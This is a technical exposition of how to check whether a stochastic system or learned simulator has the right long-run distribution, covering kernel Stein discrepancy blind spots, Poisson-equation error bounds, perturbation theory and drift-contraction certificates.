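With a sufficiently rich kernel and mild conditions on the two densities, the KSD is zero only if the system's distribution is the target. In practice, the estimate is small but not zero, so it matters whether a sequence of samples whose KSD tends to zero must converge to the target. Convergence here usually means weak convergence, in which the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the target.

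Gorham and Mackey prove results for targets that have a Lipschitz score (one whose rate of change is bounded) and are "distantly dissipative". Roughly, the latter means that the score pulls any two sufficiently distant points towards each other at a rate proportional to the distance between them. Mixtures of normal distributions with the same covariance satisfy both conditions. For these targets, all the common kernels guarantee weak convergence in one dimension, but the Gaussian and Matérn kernels do not in three or more dimensions, even when the target is a standard normal.

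The reason is that a growing set of points can spread out to infinity while its KSD tends to zero. Suppose n points fill a ball in d dimensions, with neighbours at least r apart. The ball needs a radius of about r·n^(1/d). If r is large, a light-tailed kernel gives almost nothing for pairs of different points, so nearly all of the KSD comes from pairing each point with itself. For a normal target, these self-pairs contribute about r²n^(2/d)/n. When d is at least 3, this tends to zero as n grows, provided that r grows slowly.

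A kernel with heavier tails prevents this. Gorham and Mackey prove that with the inverse multiquadric kernel, (c² + ‖x − y‖²)^β with β between −1 and 0, a discrepancy that tends to zero implies weak convergence to these targets in any dimension. This kernel is now the usual choice, most often with β = −½. The guarantee concerns the limit, however, and the textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) warns that the discrepancy may control convergence only loosely in unfavourable settings.

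Weak convergence, like a small total variation distance, does not control the averages of unbounded quantities such as energy or squared speed. Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies*, using a standard normal target in five dimensions. They mix n correct samples with one stray point of weight 1/(n + 1), placed at √(n + 1) in every coordinate. The stray point's weight vanishes as n grows, but the point always adds 1 to the average square of each coordinate, so that average tends to 2 instead of 1. The KSD with the inverse multiquadric kernel still tends to zero. They prove that bounded kernels of this kind cannot control second moments for such targets, and they construct kernels that can, by adding functions that grow with distance. With these kernels, the KSD tends to zero exactly when the samples converge in the matching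 Wasserstein distance.

Kernels that control higher moments make the test more sensitive to outliers. *Stein Π-Importance Sampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares such kernels on a one-dimensional mixture. Far from the origin, pairing a state x with itself contributes about x² with the kernel for first moments and about x⁶ with the kernel for third moments, so a single distant state can dominate the estimate.

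### Why wrong mode weights pass

Now consider a target with two modes, 0.2·N(−3, 1) + 0.8·N(3, 1), and a system that visits both modes equally often. Each mode has the right shape, but the share of time on the left is 50% instead of 20%. The target's score is

s(x) = −(x − 3) − 6r(x), where r(x) = 1/(1 + 4e^(6x)).

Here r(x) is the probability that a state at x came from the left component. The weights appear only in the factor 4, which is 0.8/0.2 and would be 1 if the weights were equal. At x = 3, r is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ with the actual weights and 15 × 10⁻⁹ with equal weights, so the score changes by 7 × 10⁻⁸. At x = −3, the score changes by less than 3 × 10⁻⁷. One standard deviation from either mode towards the gap, the change is at most about 0.0001. The change is large only in the gap. At x = 0, the target's score is 1.8, and with equal weights it would be 0, but only 0.6% of the system's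 states lie within 0.5 of that point.

If k(x, x) = 1, as for the Gaussian kernel, no function in the unit ball exceeds 1 anywhere, so the KSD is at most the average of |s − s_q| over the system's states, which is 0.0091. KSD² is therefore at most about 0.00008. With a kernel of width 1, the self-pairs in a sample of 1,000 correct states add about 0.002 to the estimate of KSD², more than twenty times that bound.

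The constant function g = 1 attains this residual of 0.0091, but the residual reaches two standard errors only with about 45,000 independent samples. With the modes at −4 and 4, this takes more than 40 million. By contrast, the target's mean is 1.8 and the system's is 0, so a dozen samples would reveal the error if the target's mean were known.

Some functions detect the weights directly. For one such g, Tg is a step function, equal to 1 left of zero and 0 to the right, minus a constant, so its residual is the full error of 0.3 in the left-hand share. But this g rises to about 46 in the gap, and scaling it down to fit the unit ball reduces its residual to below 0.007.

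The convergence theorem still covers this target, so the KSD would detect the error with enough samples, but the number required grows very quickly as the modes separate. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes the same weakness in score matching, a method for fitting densities through their scores. If almost no samples fall between two components, the samples provide too little evidence to determine the components' weights.

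Minimising the KSD can even distort mode weights that were correct in the original sample. Stein thinning compresses a long run by repeatedly choosing the state that gives the selected set the lowest KSD. In *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning*, Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023) drew 3,000 samples from a two-dimensional version of the target above, with the true weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and used Stein thinning to select 300 of them. Over 100 repetitions, an average of 53% of the selected states were in the left mode, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

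They also prove why the share comes out near one half. If a fraction w of the selected states is on the left, and the modes are too far apart for the kernel to connect them, then approximately

KSD² = w²A + (1 − w)²B,

where A and B are the squared KSDs of the left and right groups on their own. When the groups have the same shape, A and B are nearly equal and the minimum is at w = ½, whatever the target's weights.

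Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, measured the KSD test's power, its probability of rejecting a wrong system, on an equal mixture of two normal distributions. They drew 1,000 samples from only one component, so the samples missed half of the target. Once the modes were 6 or more standard deviations apart, the test at the 5% level rejected these samples only about 5% of the time, as often as it would reject samples from the target itself. A system that never leaves one of two regimes this far apart would therefore usually pass.

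### Repairs and what they cost

Liu and colleagues perturb the samples before testing them. They apply a transition kernel that leaves the target distribution unchanged and proposes jumps between modes, accepting or rejecting each jump according to the ratio of target densities. Samples from the target keep the same distribution, but if the samples give the modes the wrong weights, the jumps distort the shape of each mode, which a score-based test can detect. The jumps must land slightly off-centre, because a jump that maps one mode exactly onto the other changes the weights but not the shapes.

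On a one-dimensional mixture with modes 6 apart, the perturbed tests rejected samples with the wrong mode weights almost every time, while the ordinary KSD test's rejection rate stayed near 5%. The perturbed tests also had more power on a 50-dimensional mixture of 20 components, where the ordinary tests performed poorly. In a third problem, locating sensors from noisy distances, the sampler clearly missed some modes at one setting. One of the two perturbed tests rejected its output in 8 of 10 runs, while the other perturbed test and the ordinary KSD test never rejected it.

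The method must first find the modes and their shapes by running an optimiser from many starting points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can be very difficult in high dimension. The jumps suit modes with roughly elliptical contours, and the version that tunes the jump length must hold out some of the data.

For thinning, Bénard and colleagues add a penalty of −λ log p(x) to the KSD to favour states where the target density is high. On the 0.2 and 0.8 example, this reduced the left-hand share from 53% to 11%, which is closer to the true 20% but too low. They prove that some value of λ usually gives the right share, but users cannot find it without already knowing the weights. The default is λ = 1/m, where m is the number of selected states. The penalty depends on a mode's height, not its total probability. In one dimension, a mode with weight 0.8 is as high as one with weight 0.2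 if it is four times as wide, and the penalty then favours neither.

Both repairs use ratios of the target density between distant points, which the scores at the samples do not provide, and changing the kernel does not add this information. Kanagawa and colleagues tried changing it on an equal mixture in five dimensions, with modes about 45 standard deviations apart. With a fixed kernel width, the KSD of 500 samples did not change with the fraction of samples in each mode. When they chose the width to maximise an estimate of the test's power, the KSD fell as the fraction approached one half, which they took as improved sensitivity. But at this separation, the score at each sample would be the same to any practical precision if the target's weights were 0.1 and 0.9. The same samples would therefore give the same KSD, and its minimum would still be at one half, which is wrong for that target.

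Another approach is to add noise to both the target and the samples until the modes overlap. In the example, noise of variance 8 widens each mode to a standard deviation of 3, and the score at x = 3 becomes −0.022 with the true weights and −0.079 with equal weights. The difference is nearly a million times larger than without noise. For most targets, however, nobody can compute the score of the noised density. Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, are an exception because they learn these scores in training. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) finds that they can get the weights right. However, *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that at any fixed noise level, moving the components apart can weaken the signal again. *A Diffusive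 Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) points out that the insensitivity can persist even after averaging over noise levels, and shows that matching second derivatives of the log density does not remove it.

### Loss of power in high dimension

Even with a single mode, the KSD becomes less sensitive as the dimension grows. Suppose the target is a standard normal in d dimensions and the system has an error of 0.3 in the mean of one coordinate. With a Gaussian kernel of width √d, this error adds about 0.09/e, or 0.03, to KSD² in any high dimension. But every correct coordinate adds noise, and the standard deviation of the estimate scales as √d/n, where n is the number of samples. The effect reaches three standard deviations with about 170 independent samples in 10 dimensions and about 1,500 samples in 1,000 dimensions. If the width stays at 1 instead, the required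 number of samples grows exponentially with d, because almost all pairs of states are so far apart that the kernel is nearly zero.

The theoretical guarantees weaken much faster as the dimension d grows. Kanagawa and colleagues bound the largest error in the average of any function from a class of smooth functions with slope at most 1. For one of their kernels, the bound is proportional to the KSD raised to a power of about 1/(3 + 7d/6). Halving the bound requires reducing the KSD by a factor of 18 in one dimension and about 26,000 in 10 dimensions. They say this rate may not be the best possible, but a strong dependence on dimension seems hard to avoid. The KSD of n correct independent samples shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension, while their Wasserstein distance from the target shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). Halving the Wasserstein distance in 10 dimensions therefore takes about 1,000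 times as many samples.

One proposed remedy is the sliced KSD, which uses test fields that point in a single direction and vary along a single direction. In the example above, a slice along the faulty coordinate would need no more samples in 1,000 dimensions than in one, but searching for that direction uses up data. Fisher and Oates list sliced, stochastic and conditional Stein discrepancies among the newer variants, and caution that only some of the newer variants have proofs that a small value implies convergence.

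### Comparing with samples from the target

A verifier who has samples from the target can compare them directly with the system's states. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two averages of any function in the unit ball of a kernel space. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2E[k(X, Z)],

where X and X′ come from the system and Z and Z′ from the target. The KSD is a special case in which k₀ replaces k. Every function in the space of k₀ averages zero under the target, so the two terms with Z vanish and nobody needs target samples.

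For two distributions with modes at −3 and 3, one with 50% of its probability in the left mode and the other with 20%, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives an MMD² of 0.10, over 1,000 times the upper limit on KSD² in the same example. The Wasserstein distance is 1.8, because 30% of the probability has to move a distance of 6. Both MMD and the Wasserstein distance detect the wrong weights easily because the target samples show how often each mode should occur.

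The main drawback of an MMD test is that it needs samples from the target. Chwialkowski and colleagues note that too few reduce the test's power, too many waste computation, and the right number is not obvious. Target samples that come from another simulation may also have the wrong weights. Correlated runs need special treatment in this test too. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) shows that the usual calibration, which shuffles the two samples together, fails for such runs, and gives a version with correlated random weights that works.

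## When a small test residual means a small error

The more slowly a system mixes, the smaller the residual of a generator test or Stein test needs to be. A residual of 0.001 is usually harmless if the starting state stops affecting the system within ten steps. If the effect lasts for a million steps, the long-run proportions can be completely wrong even when the residual is a thousand times smaller.

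### The Poisson equation

Let π be the system's actual stationary distribution and μ the distribution that someone claims is stationary. We want to know the error μ(f) − π(f) in the average of some quantity f, such as the share of time a robot spends working. A test gives the average one-step change of a test function instead. The Poisson equation connects the two:

(I − P)h = f − π(f),

where I leaves a function unchanged and h is the function to solve for. Averaging both sides over μ gives

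μ(f) − π(f) = −E_μ[Ph − h].

The error in f equals the residual of h, apart from the sign. Glynn, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Computable Bounds on the Solution to Poisson's Equation for General Harris Chains*, note that adding a constant to a solution of Poisson's equation gives another solution, so only differences in h between states matter.

For the delivery robot, let f again be 1 when the robot is working and 0 when it is idle. Then h = 2.5f solves the equation, since h − Ph is 0.25 when the robot is working and −0.75 when it is idle. If someone claims an even split, the residual of f is 0.1, as before, but the residual of h is 0.25, which is how far the claimed share of working time falls below the true share.

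The factor of 2.5 reflects the robot's mixing speed. If the system converges fast enough, one solution is

h(x) = Σₙ [(Pⁿf)(x) − π(f)], summed over n = 0, 1, 2, …

The value h(x) is the total amount by which f is expected to exceed its long-run average after a start at x. Suppose each step multiplies the total variation distance between any two distributions by at most a contraction factor ρ < 1. If the values of f span a range of 1, those of Pⁿf span at most ρⁿ, and those of h span at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ). The robot has ρ = 0.6, which limits the span of h to 2.5. So if every function with values between 0 and 1 has a residual of at most r, the error in the average of any such function is at most r/(1 − ρ).

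Seneta points out in *Perturbation of the stationary distribution measured by ergodicity coefficients* that the residual also shrinks by at least the factor ρ at each step when the claimed distribution is run forward. For the even split, the residuals are 0.1, 0.06, 0.036 and so on, which add up to the error of 0.25. If the residual has hardly changed after 100 steps, the system mixes slowly, and even a small residual may add up to a large error.

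In continuous time, the equation becomes −Lh = f − π(f). The field that rose to about 46 in the Stein test for wrong mode weights is, up to sign, the gradient of such an h when f measures the share of time spent on the left. Kanagawa and colleagues prove explicit error bounds for the KSD using upper bounds, called Stein factors, on the derivatives of these solutions.

### From one-step error to long-run error

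A similar argument applies to a learned model. Let P be the true kernel with stationary distribution π, and let P̃ be the model's kernel with stationary distribution π̃. Let D be a distance that P contracts by the factor ρ. Since each kernel leaves its own stationary distribution unchanged,

D(π̃, π) = D(π̃P̃, πP) ≤ D(π̃P̃, π̃P) + D(π̃P, πP) ≤ e + ρD(π̃, π).

The middle step is the triangle inequality. Its first term compares one step of the model with one step of the true system from the same starting distribution, so it is at most e, the model's largest one-step error from any state. If D(π̃, π) is finite, rearranging gives

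D(π̃, π) ≤ e/(1 − ρ).

If the model and the true system start from the same state, their distributions after n steps differ by at most e(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ). This bound is close to ne at first and levels off only after roughly 1/(1 − ρ) steps, so a rollout much shorter than that may show only a small part of the eventual error.

Mitrophanov (2005), in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved bounds of this kind for total variation distance. He assumed that the unperturbed chain is uniformly ergodic, meaning it converges exponentially fast at a rate that does not depend on where it starts. This holds for any chain with finitely many states that converges to a unique distribution, but often fails when the state space is unbounded.

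Mitrophanov also showed that it can help to treat several steps as one. One of his examples is a three-state model of an ion channel, in which the channel can move between states 1 and 3 only through state 2. After one step, the distributions of runs started from states 1 and 3 barely overlap, so ρ is about 0.999. If the one-step error is 0.0003, the basic bound is 0.3. Grouping the steps into blocks of 50 reduces it to 0.034. The two stationary distributions actually differ by about 0.007.

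Rudolf and Schweizer (2015) proved a version for Wasserstein distance in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*. They assume that the distance between two runs' distributions after n steps is at most Cρⁿ times the distance between the starting points, and C then multiplies the bound. Their version also allows the one-step error to grow without limit far from the origin.

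### A slow chain with two states

Call the two states of the once-in-a-million chain A and B. Its stationary weights are ½ and ½, and its contraction factor is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose a learned model has the right probability of switching from B to A, 10⁻⁶, but switches from A to B with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶. The model's stationary weights are ¼ and ¾, because ¼ × (3 × 10⁻⁶) = ¾ × 10⁻⁶. The one-step error is only 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the long-run error is 0.25. For the delivery robot, a one-step error of the same size would change the long-run proportions by at most 5 × 10⁻⁶.

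For the slow chain, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1, which guarantees nothing. It is four times too large because it uses the largest error for every state, whereas the model is wrong only in A, where it spends a quarter of its time. The bound still holds with the average error over π̃, which is 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing this by 2 × 10⁻⁶ gives 0.25, which is the actual error.

A stationarity test does no better. If someone claims weights w and 1 − w, the residual of any function with values between 0 and 1 is at most 10⁻⁶ × |1 − 2w|. This is never above 10⁻⁶, even for the claim that the system is always in A, which is wrong by 0.5. The solution of the Poisson equation is h = 500,000f, so multiplying the residual of f by 500,000 gives the true error. A verifier who knows the switching probabilities exactly can do this calculation. A verifier who can only simulate single steps from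 the claimed distribution would need about 16 million steps for the residual for weights of ¼ and ¾ to reach two standard errors.

Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, observe that many stationary distributions are extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others, and they derive bounds that distinguish the two. In the slow chain, the ratio of the two tiny switching probabilities determines the weights, so each probability must have a small relative error. Estimating both to within about 10% takes around 100 observed switches in each direction, which requires about 200 million steps.

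### Where the one-step error has to be small

The derivation averages the error over the states that the model visits in the long run, which may not be the states in the data. Suppose a model of the delivery robot has a third state, "off the map". The real robot never goes there, and if someone put it there, it would be idle a minute later. The model goes there with probability 10⁻⁶ per minute and never leaves. Its one-step error is 10⁻⁶ on every state in the data, but its stationary distribution puts all the probability off the map, so the long-run error is 1.

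In their survey of these bounds, *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024) point out that the true kernel and the model can swap roles. The error is then averaged over π, which held-out data can represent, and ρ is the contraction factor of the model, whose equations the developer has. In the example, the average error over π is 10⁻⁶. The model's contraction factor is 1 − 10⁻⁶, because its next-state distributions from the trap and from the other states barely overlap. This gives a correct bound of 1.

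This is probably the most practical form of the bound for learned models, but it is hard to apply for two reasons. First, the one-step error is a distance between two distributions of the next state, while data usually contain only one next state for each state. Second, the data have to come from the true long-run distribution, so a log that covers only one of two regimes is not enough.

A model that omits part of the state also has a minimum one-step error, however much data it learns from. In *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts*, Armegioiu (2026) considers learned simulators of fluid flow that take only the coarse features of the current state as input. He proves that if two histories lead to the same coarse state but to next-state distributions a distance δ apart, a model without memory must be wrong by at least δ/2 for one of them. With δ = 0.02 and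 ρ = 0.99, a bound based on the largest one-step error is therefore at least 1.

### Finding out how fast the system mixes

The contraction factor of a real system is usually unknown, and proving one requires separate certificates. Estimating it from data is hardest when the system mixes slowly. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) compares one-step predictors trained on a single run with predictors trained on independent samples. The two performed almost equally when the system had one mode and mixed fast. With two modes and slow switching, the single-run predictor's error was unstable and took much longer to settle. Slow mixing can therefore increase both the one-step error and the factor that multiplies it.

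A model's contraction factor, ρ, can sometimes be used to bound the real system's. Rudolf and colleagues use the triangle inequality to show that if the one-step error in total variation is at most e from every state, the two factors differ by at most 2e. This shows that the real system's factor is below 1 only if 2e is smaller than 1 − ρ. For the faulty model of the slow chain, 2e and 1 − ρ both equal 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound shows only that the true factor is at most 1, which was already known.

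If only one quantity f matters, one can instead solve the Poisson equation for it numerically. Qu, Blanchet and Glynn (2025), in *Deep Learning for Markov Chains*, train neural networks to do this without knowing π(f). If an approximate solution ĥ makes ĥ − Pĥ − f vary by at most η over the whole state space, then −E_μ[Pĥ − ĥ] is within η of the true error in f. However, training checks the equation only at sampled states. For closely related equations whose solutions have bounded slope, Qu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of samples and d the dimension. Halving this error takes about 3 times as many samples in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten.

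### Choosing a distance that contracts

Some systems converge but do not contract in total variation. Let the next state be X/2 or X/2 + ½, each with probability one half. The stationary distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. A run from a single starting point has only 2ⁿ possible states after n steps, so its total variation distance from the uniform distribution is always 1. The Wasserstein distance halves at every step, so the bound in that distance is 2e. Qu, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Computable Bounds on Convergence of Markov Chains in Wasserstein Distance*, note that convergence in total variation can also fail for stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size.

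A weighted norm can help when the one-step error has no upper limit. Suppose the true system is X′ = 0.9X + Z, where Z is positive random noise with mean 1, and the model has 0.91 instead of 0.9. In Wasserstein distance, the one-step error at x is 0.01|x|, which has no maximum, so the basic bound is infinite. Rudolf and Schweizer divide the error at each state by a weight V(x), here 1 + |x|, which leaves at most 0.01. They also need a limit on V's average under the model. Each step takes V to at most 0.91V + 1.09 on average, so its stationary average is at most 1.09/0.09 ≈ 12.1. The bound on the distance between the stationary distributions is therefore 0.01 × 12.1/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 1.21. The true distance is 1.11, the difference between the stationary means of 10 and 11.11.

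Other systems pull states together in some regions but push them apart in others. Changing the metric can deal with this. Suppose that one step from region 1 multiplies small distances by 1.5 but always leads to region 2, where a step multiplies them by 0.4 and may lead back. If the new metric counts every metre in region 1 as two, a step from region 1 multiplies distances by 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a step from region 2 by at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the system contracts with ρ = 0.8. The one-step error may double in the new metric, which gives a bound of 2e/0.2 = 10e. Qu and colleagues develop this approach for general weights. But changing the metric cannot speed up a slow system. For example, a metric on the slow chain's two states is a single number, and rescaling it leaves the chain's contraction factor unchanged.

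A third option is to require contraction and a small one-step error only in a region where both systems spend nearly all their time. *Ergodicity of Approximate MCMC Chains with Applications to Large Data Sets* (Pillai and Smith, 2014) does this, adding terms to the bound for the chance of leaving the region. That chance grows with the length of the run. But comparing stationary distributions requires only a run long enough for the true system's starting point to have little effect, because the model's stationary distribution stays the same as the model runs. The method still requires evidence that the model rarely leaves the region when started from its own stationary distribution. The model with a trap off the map would fail this condition.

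Without contraction or some other mixing property, the guarantees are much weaker. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) proves a bound for learned systems without assuming mixing, but the bound grows exponentially with time. If distances can grow by 10% per step, an error of 0.001 at each step can accumulate to about 138 after 100 steps. Deterministic chaotic systems separate nearby states in this way, so the bound e/(1 − ρ) does not apply to them.

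### When the bound is too pessimistic

The general bound can also be far too large, because it adds up one-step errors without allowing for cancellation. *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing* (Lin, Smith and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with independent coins. At each step, the system picks a coin at random and flips it again. Suppose there are 10,000 fair coins, and the model gives each a 0.501 probability of heads. The one-step error is 0.001 and the system takes on the order of 10,000 steps to forget its start, so a bound proportional to their product is about 10, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. But the mean number of heads is 5,010 in the model instead of 5,000, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 50, and the actual distance is about 0.08.

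In this example the squares of the local errors add up, so a one-step error well below 1/√τ is small enough, where τ is the time the system takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. The general bound requires an error well below 1/τ. Lin and colleagues prove similar results for several kinds of Gibbs sampler, which update one variable or a small block at a time. Their main condition is that the influence of one variable on another fades exponentially with the distance between them. A large system that switches slowly between two regimes will often break this condition, because distant parts have to be in the same regime.

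## Certifying convergence by drift and contraction

The bounds in the previous section need a contraction factor, which a finite run of a slow system estimates poorly. We can instead prove one with a certificate, which is a function V of the state that satisfies a single-step inequality at every state. This inequality has consequences for all future steps.

### Drift brings a system back

Let V be a non-negative function that is large far from where the system should be. The Foster–Lyapunov drift condition requires constants γ < 1 and K such that

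PV(x) ≤ γV(x) + K

for every state x, where PV(x) is the expected value of V one step after x. Applying the inequality n times shows that the expected value of V after n steps is at most γⁿV(x) + K/(1 − γ).

A simple example is the Gaussian chain X′ = X/2 + √¾ Z, where Z is a fresh standard normal vector in d dimensions. Its stationary distribution is the standard normal, and the chain converges at a rate of ½ per step for every d. With V = ‖x‖², PV = V/4 + 3d/4, so γ = ¼ and K = 3d/4. The limit K/(1 − γ) is d, which equals the stationary average of ‖x‖².

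Outside the region where V is at most 2K/(1 − γ), the drift condition implies that the expected value of V after one step is at most (1 + γ)/2 times its current value. In one dimension, the region is |x| ≤ √2 and the factor is 0.625. The probability that a run starting at x = 100 has not entered the region after n steps is at most 5,000 × 0.625ⁿ, which is below 1% for n = 28.

The drift condition does not limit what happens inside the region, so it gives no rate of convergence. The chain that switches between two states once in a million steps satisfies the condition with V = 0 and K = 0, and so does the robot that never moves.

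### Minorisation makes runs meet

The classical remedy is a minorisation condition on the region. It requires a number α > 0 and a distribution ν such that

P(x, A) ≥ αν(A)

for every state x in the region and every event A. In other words, the next state comes from the same distribution ν with probability α, wherever in the region the system is. Two runs that are both in the region can therefore jump to the same state with probability α, and from then on they can stay together.

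*Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains* (Hairer and Mattingly, 2008) gives a short proof that drift and minorisation together imply a unique stationary distribution and an explicit contraction factor, in a total variation distance that gives more weight to states where V is large. For the one-dimensional Gaussian chain with minorisation on |x| ≤ 2, the next-state distributions from −2 and 2 are normal with means −1 and 1 and variance ¾. They overlap by about 0.25, so α ≈ 0.25. With the best choice of weights, the contraction factor is about 0.90, which is valid but implies slower convergence than the true rate of 0.5.

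The region must include every state where V ≤ R, for some R above 2K/(1 − γ). Hairer and Mattingly show why a smaller region can fail, using a chain like the robot that switches state every minute. Let V be 1 when the robot is idle and 2 when it is working, so that PV ≤ V/2 + 3/2. Suppose the region contains only the idle state. Then V halves whenever the robot is outside the region, and the region meets the minorisation condition with α = 1 because it has only one state, but the robot's distribution never converges. The theorem requires R > 6 here, so the region must contain both states. Minorisation then fails because the two states always have different next states.

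### Why the bounds are loose in high dimension

Qin and Hobert (2020), in *On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization*, applied a standard bound of this kind to the Gaussian chain in ten dimensions. After tuning the region and other constants, they obtained a rate of 0.99993. That rate implies that halving the distance takes about 10,000 steps, but it actually takes one.

The main problem is that the region must be large. The stationary average of V is at most K/(1 − γ), and V exceeds twice that outside the region, so the region must contain more than half of the stationary probability. In ten dimensions, any such region contains states about 6.1 apart. Their next-state distributions overlap by only 0.078, and α cannot exceed this overlap. In 100 dimensions, the states are about 20 apart and the overlap is about 9 × 10⁻⁹.

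A bound that uses only the constants in the two conditions must hold for the slowest system with those constants, so a cleverer proof would not help. Qin and Hobert construct slow systems of this kind and conclude that no such bound for the ten-dimensional chain can be below 0.922, and that the best possible bound tends to 1 as the dimension grows. In 100 dimensions, bounds that use the region described above cannot guarantee that the distance halves in fewer than 80 million steps.

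Some chains converge even though the conditions cannot hold. One example is a ring with an odd number of states, at least five, where each step moves one place left or right at random. No state is one step away from more than half of the others, so minorisation fails on any large enough region.

Treating several steps as one can solve the problem. After eight steps of the Gaussian chain in 100 dimensions, two runs that started 20 apart have means 0.08 apart, and their distributions overlap by 97%. But this calculation uses an exact formula for the eight-step distribution. Qin and Hobert say such formulas are almost never available for practical Monte Carlo chains, and the same is true of most neural networks.

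### Contraction instead of minorisation

If two copies of the Gaussian chain use the same noise Z, the noise cancels in their difference and the distance between them halves at every step. The Wasserstein distance between their distributions therefore contracts by a factor of ½ per step in any dimension. *Wasserstein-based methods for convergence complexity analysis of MCMC with applications* (Qin and Hobert, 2018) turns this into a total variation bound with the same rate. The total variation distance between the next-state distributions from x and y is at most 0.23‖x − y‖, so a Wasserstein bound after n steps gives a total variation bound after n + 1 steps.

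Most systems do not contract everywhere. Qin and Hobert also prove a version that needs contraction only in a central region, provided the system drifts back to that region and does not stretch distances too much elsewhere. With related methods, they show that if the prior is strong enough, a standard sampler for probit regression (a model of yes-or-no outcomes) has a convergence rate bounded away from 1 for any number of observations and variables.

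Choosing the region is still a compromise. Qu and colleagues note that a larger region gives stronger drift outside it but weaker contraction inside, and that the bound combines the weakest drift with the weakest contraction. For some systems, no choice of region gives a good bound.

### One inequality for drift and contraction

Qu and colleagues avoid having to choose a region by combining drift and contraction in one condition. They write the system as X_{n+1} = f_{n+1}(X_n), where the maps f₁, f₂, … are independent copies of a random map f that includes the noise. Let Df(x) be the largest factor by which f stretches very small distances near x. If f is differentiable, this is the spectral norm of its Jacobian matrix. The contractive drift condition is

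KV(x) = E[Df(x) V(f(x))] ≤ V(x) − U(x)

for every x, where V and U are functions with positive lower bounds. K is now an operator, not the constant in the drift condition.

V acts as a local unit of length, like the weights on the two regions in the previous section. A tiny segment of length δ at x has weighted length V(x)δ. After one step, its expected weighted length is at most KV(x)δ, so the condition requires an average reduction of at least U(x)δ. Unlike an ordinary drift condition, which must let V stop falling somewhere, the contractive version can hold at every state, because Df can be below 1 where V is lowest.

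In that example, a step multiplies small distances by 1.5 in region 1 and by 0.4 in region 2. Suppose the system always alternates between the two. With U = 1, the condition holds with equality if V₁ = 1 + 1.5V₂ and V₂ = 1 + 0.4V₁, which gives V₁ = 6.25 and V₂ = 3.5. Each value is the sum, over all steps, of the lengths of a segment that starts in that region with length 1. Starting from region 1, the lengths are 1, 1.5, 0.6, 0.9 and so on, which add up to 6.25.

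Qu, Blanchet and Glynn (2024), in *Deep Learning for Computing Convergence Rates of Markov Chains*, derive a convergence bound from any V that is bounded above. The state space must be convex and the expected length of the first step must be finite. Then the system has a unique stationary distribution, and

W(X_n, X_∞) ≤ C rⁿ, where r = 1 − inf U / sup V.

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution after n steps and the stationary one, inf U is the smallest value of U, and sup V is the largest value of V.

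The proof takes only a few steps. Since V is at most sup V, the reduction U is at least (inf U / sup V)V, and so KV ≤ rV. Now join X₀ and X₁ by a straight line. Each step multiplies its expected weighted length by at most r, and this length limits how far the distribution moves in one step. Adding up all the movements after step n gives a geometric series proportional to rⁿ. Dividing by inf V converts weighted length back to ordinary length. The constant is

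C = E[‖X₀ − X₁‖ V(Y)] · sup V / (inf U · inf V),

where Y is a uniformly random point on the line from X₀ to X₁. It can be estimated by simulating only the first step.

In the two-region example, r = 1 − 1/6.25 = 0.84. Distances actually shrink by a factor of 0.6 every two steps, or about 0.775 per step, so the bound is only slightly loose.

### Training a network to find V

Finding V by hand is hard for realistic systems. The Deep Contractive Drift Calculator, which Qu and colleagues introduce in the 2024 paper, trains a neural network to represent V. It solves the equality KV = V − U, usually with a constant U, instead of the inequality.

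The inequality is harder to train on because sample estimates of its natural loss are biased. That loss is the average amount by which KV − V + U exceeds zero, and KV is an expectation over the noise, which training has to estimate. If the true value of KV − V + U at some state is 0 and the estimate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimated excess is ½ on average, even though the inequality holds.

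For the equality, the loss is the average squared residual. Its gradient at each state is twice the product of two expectations, the residual and its derivative with respect to the network's weights. Two simulated steps from the same state, with independent noise, are enough to estimate this gradient without bias. One step estimates the residual and the other estimates its derivative, and because the estimates are independent, their product is also unbiased.

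Requiring equality loses no generality, because Qu and colleagues prove that if the inequality has a non-negative finite solution, so does the equality. Using the equation KV = rV instead would require knowing r before training, and that equation may have no solution even when KV ≤ rV does. For systems that converge more slowly than exponentially, one can solve several equations in turn. For example, solving KV₁ = V₁ − V₀ and then KV₂ = V₂ − V₁ gives a bound that falls like 1/n.

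Qu and colleagues tested the method on three systems with one or two dimensions, with U = 0.1 in each case. Each training run took less than ten minutes on a laptop.

| System | Dimensions | Largest V | Largest estimate of KV − V | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch gradient descent | 2 | 91.87 | −0.0986 | 0.99893 |
| Tandem queue | 2 | 3.78 | −0.0668 | 0.983 |
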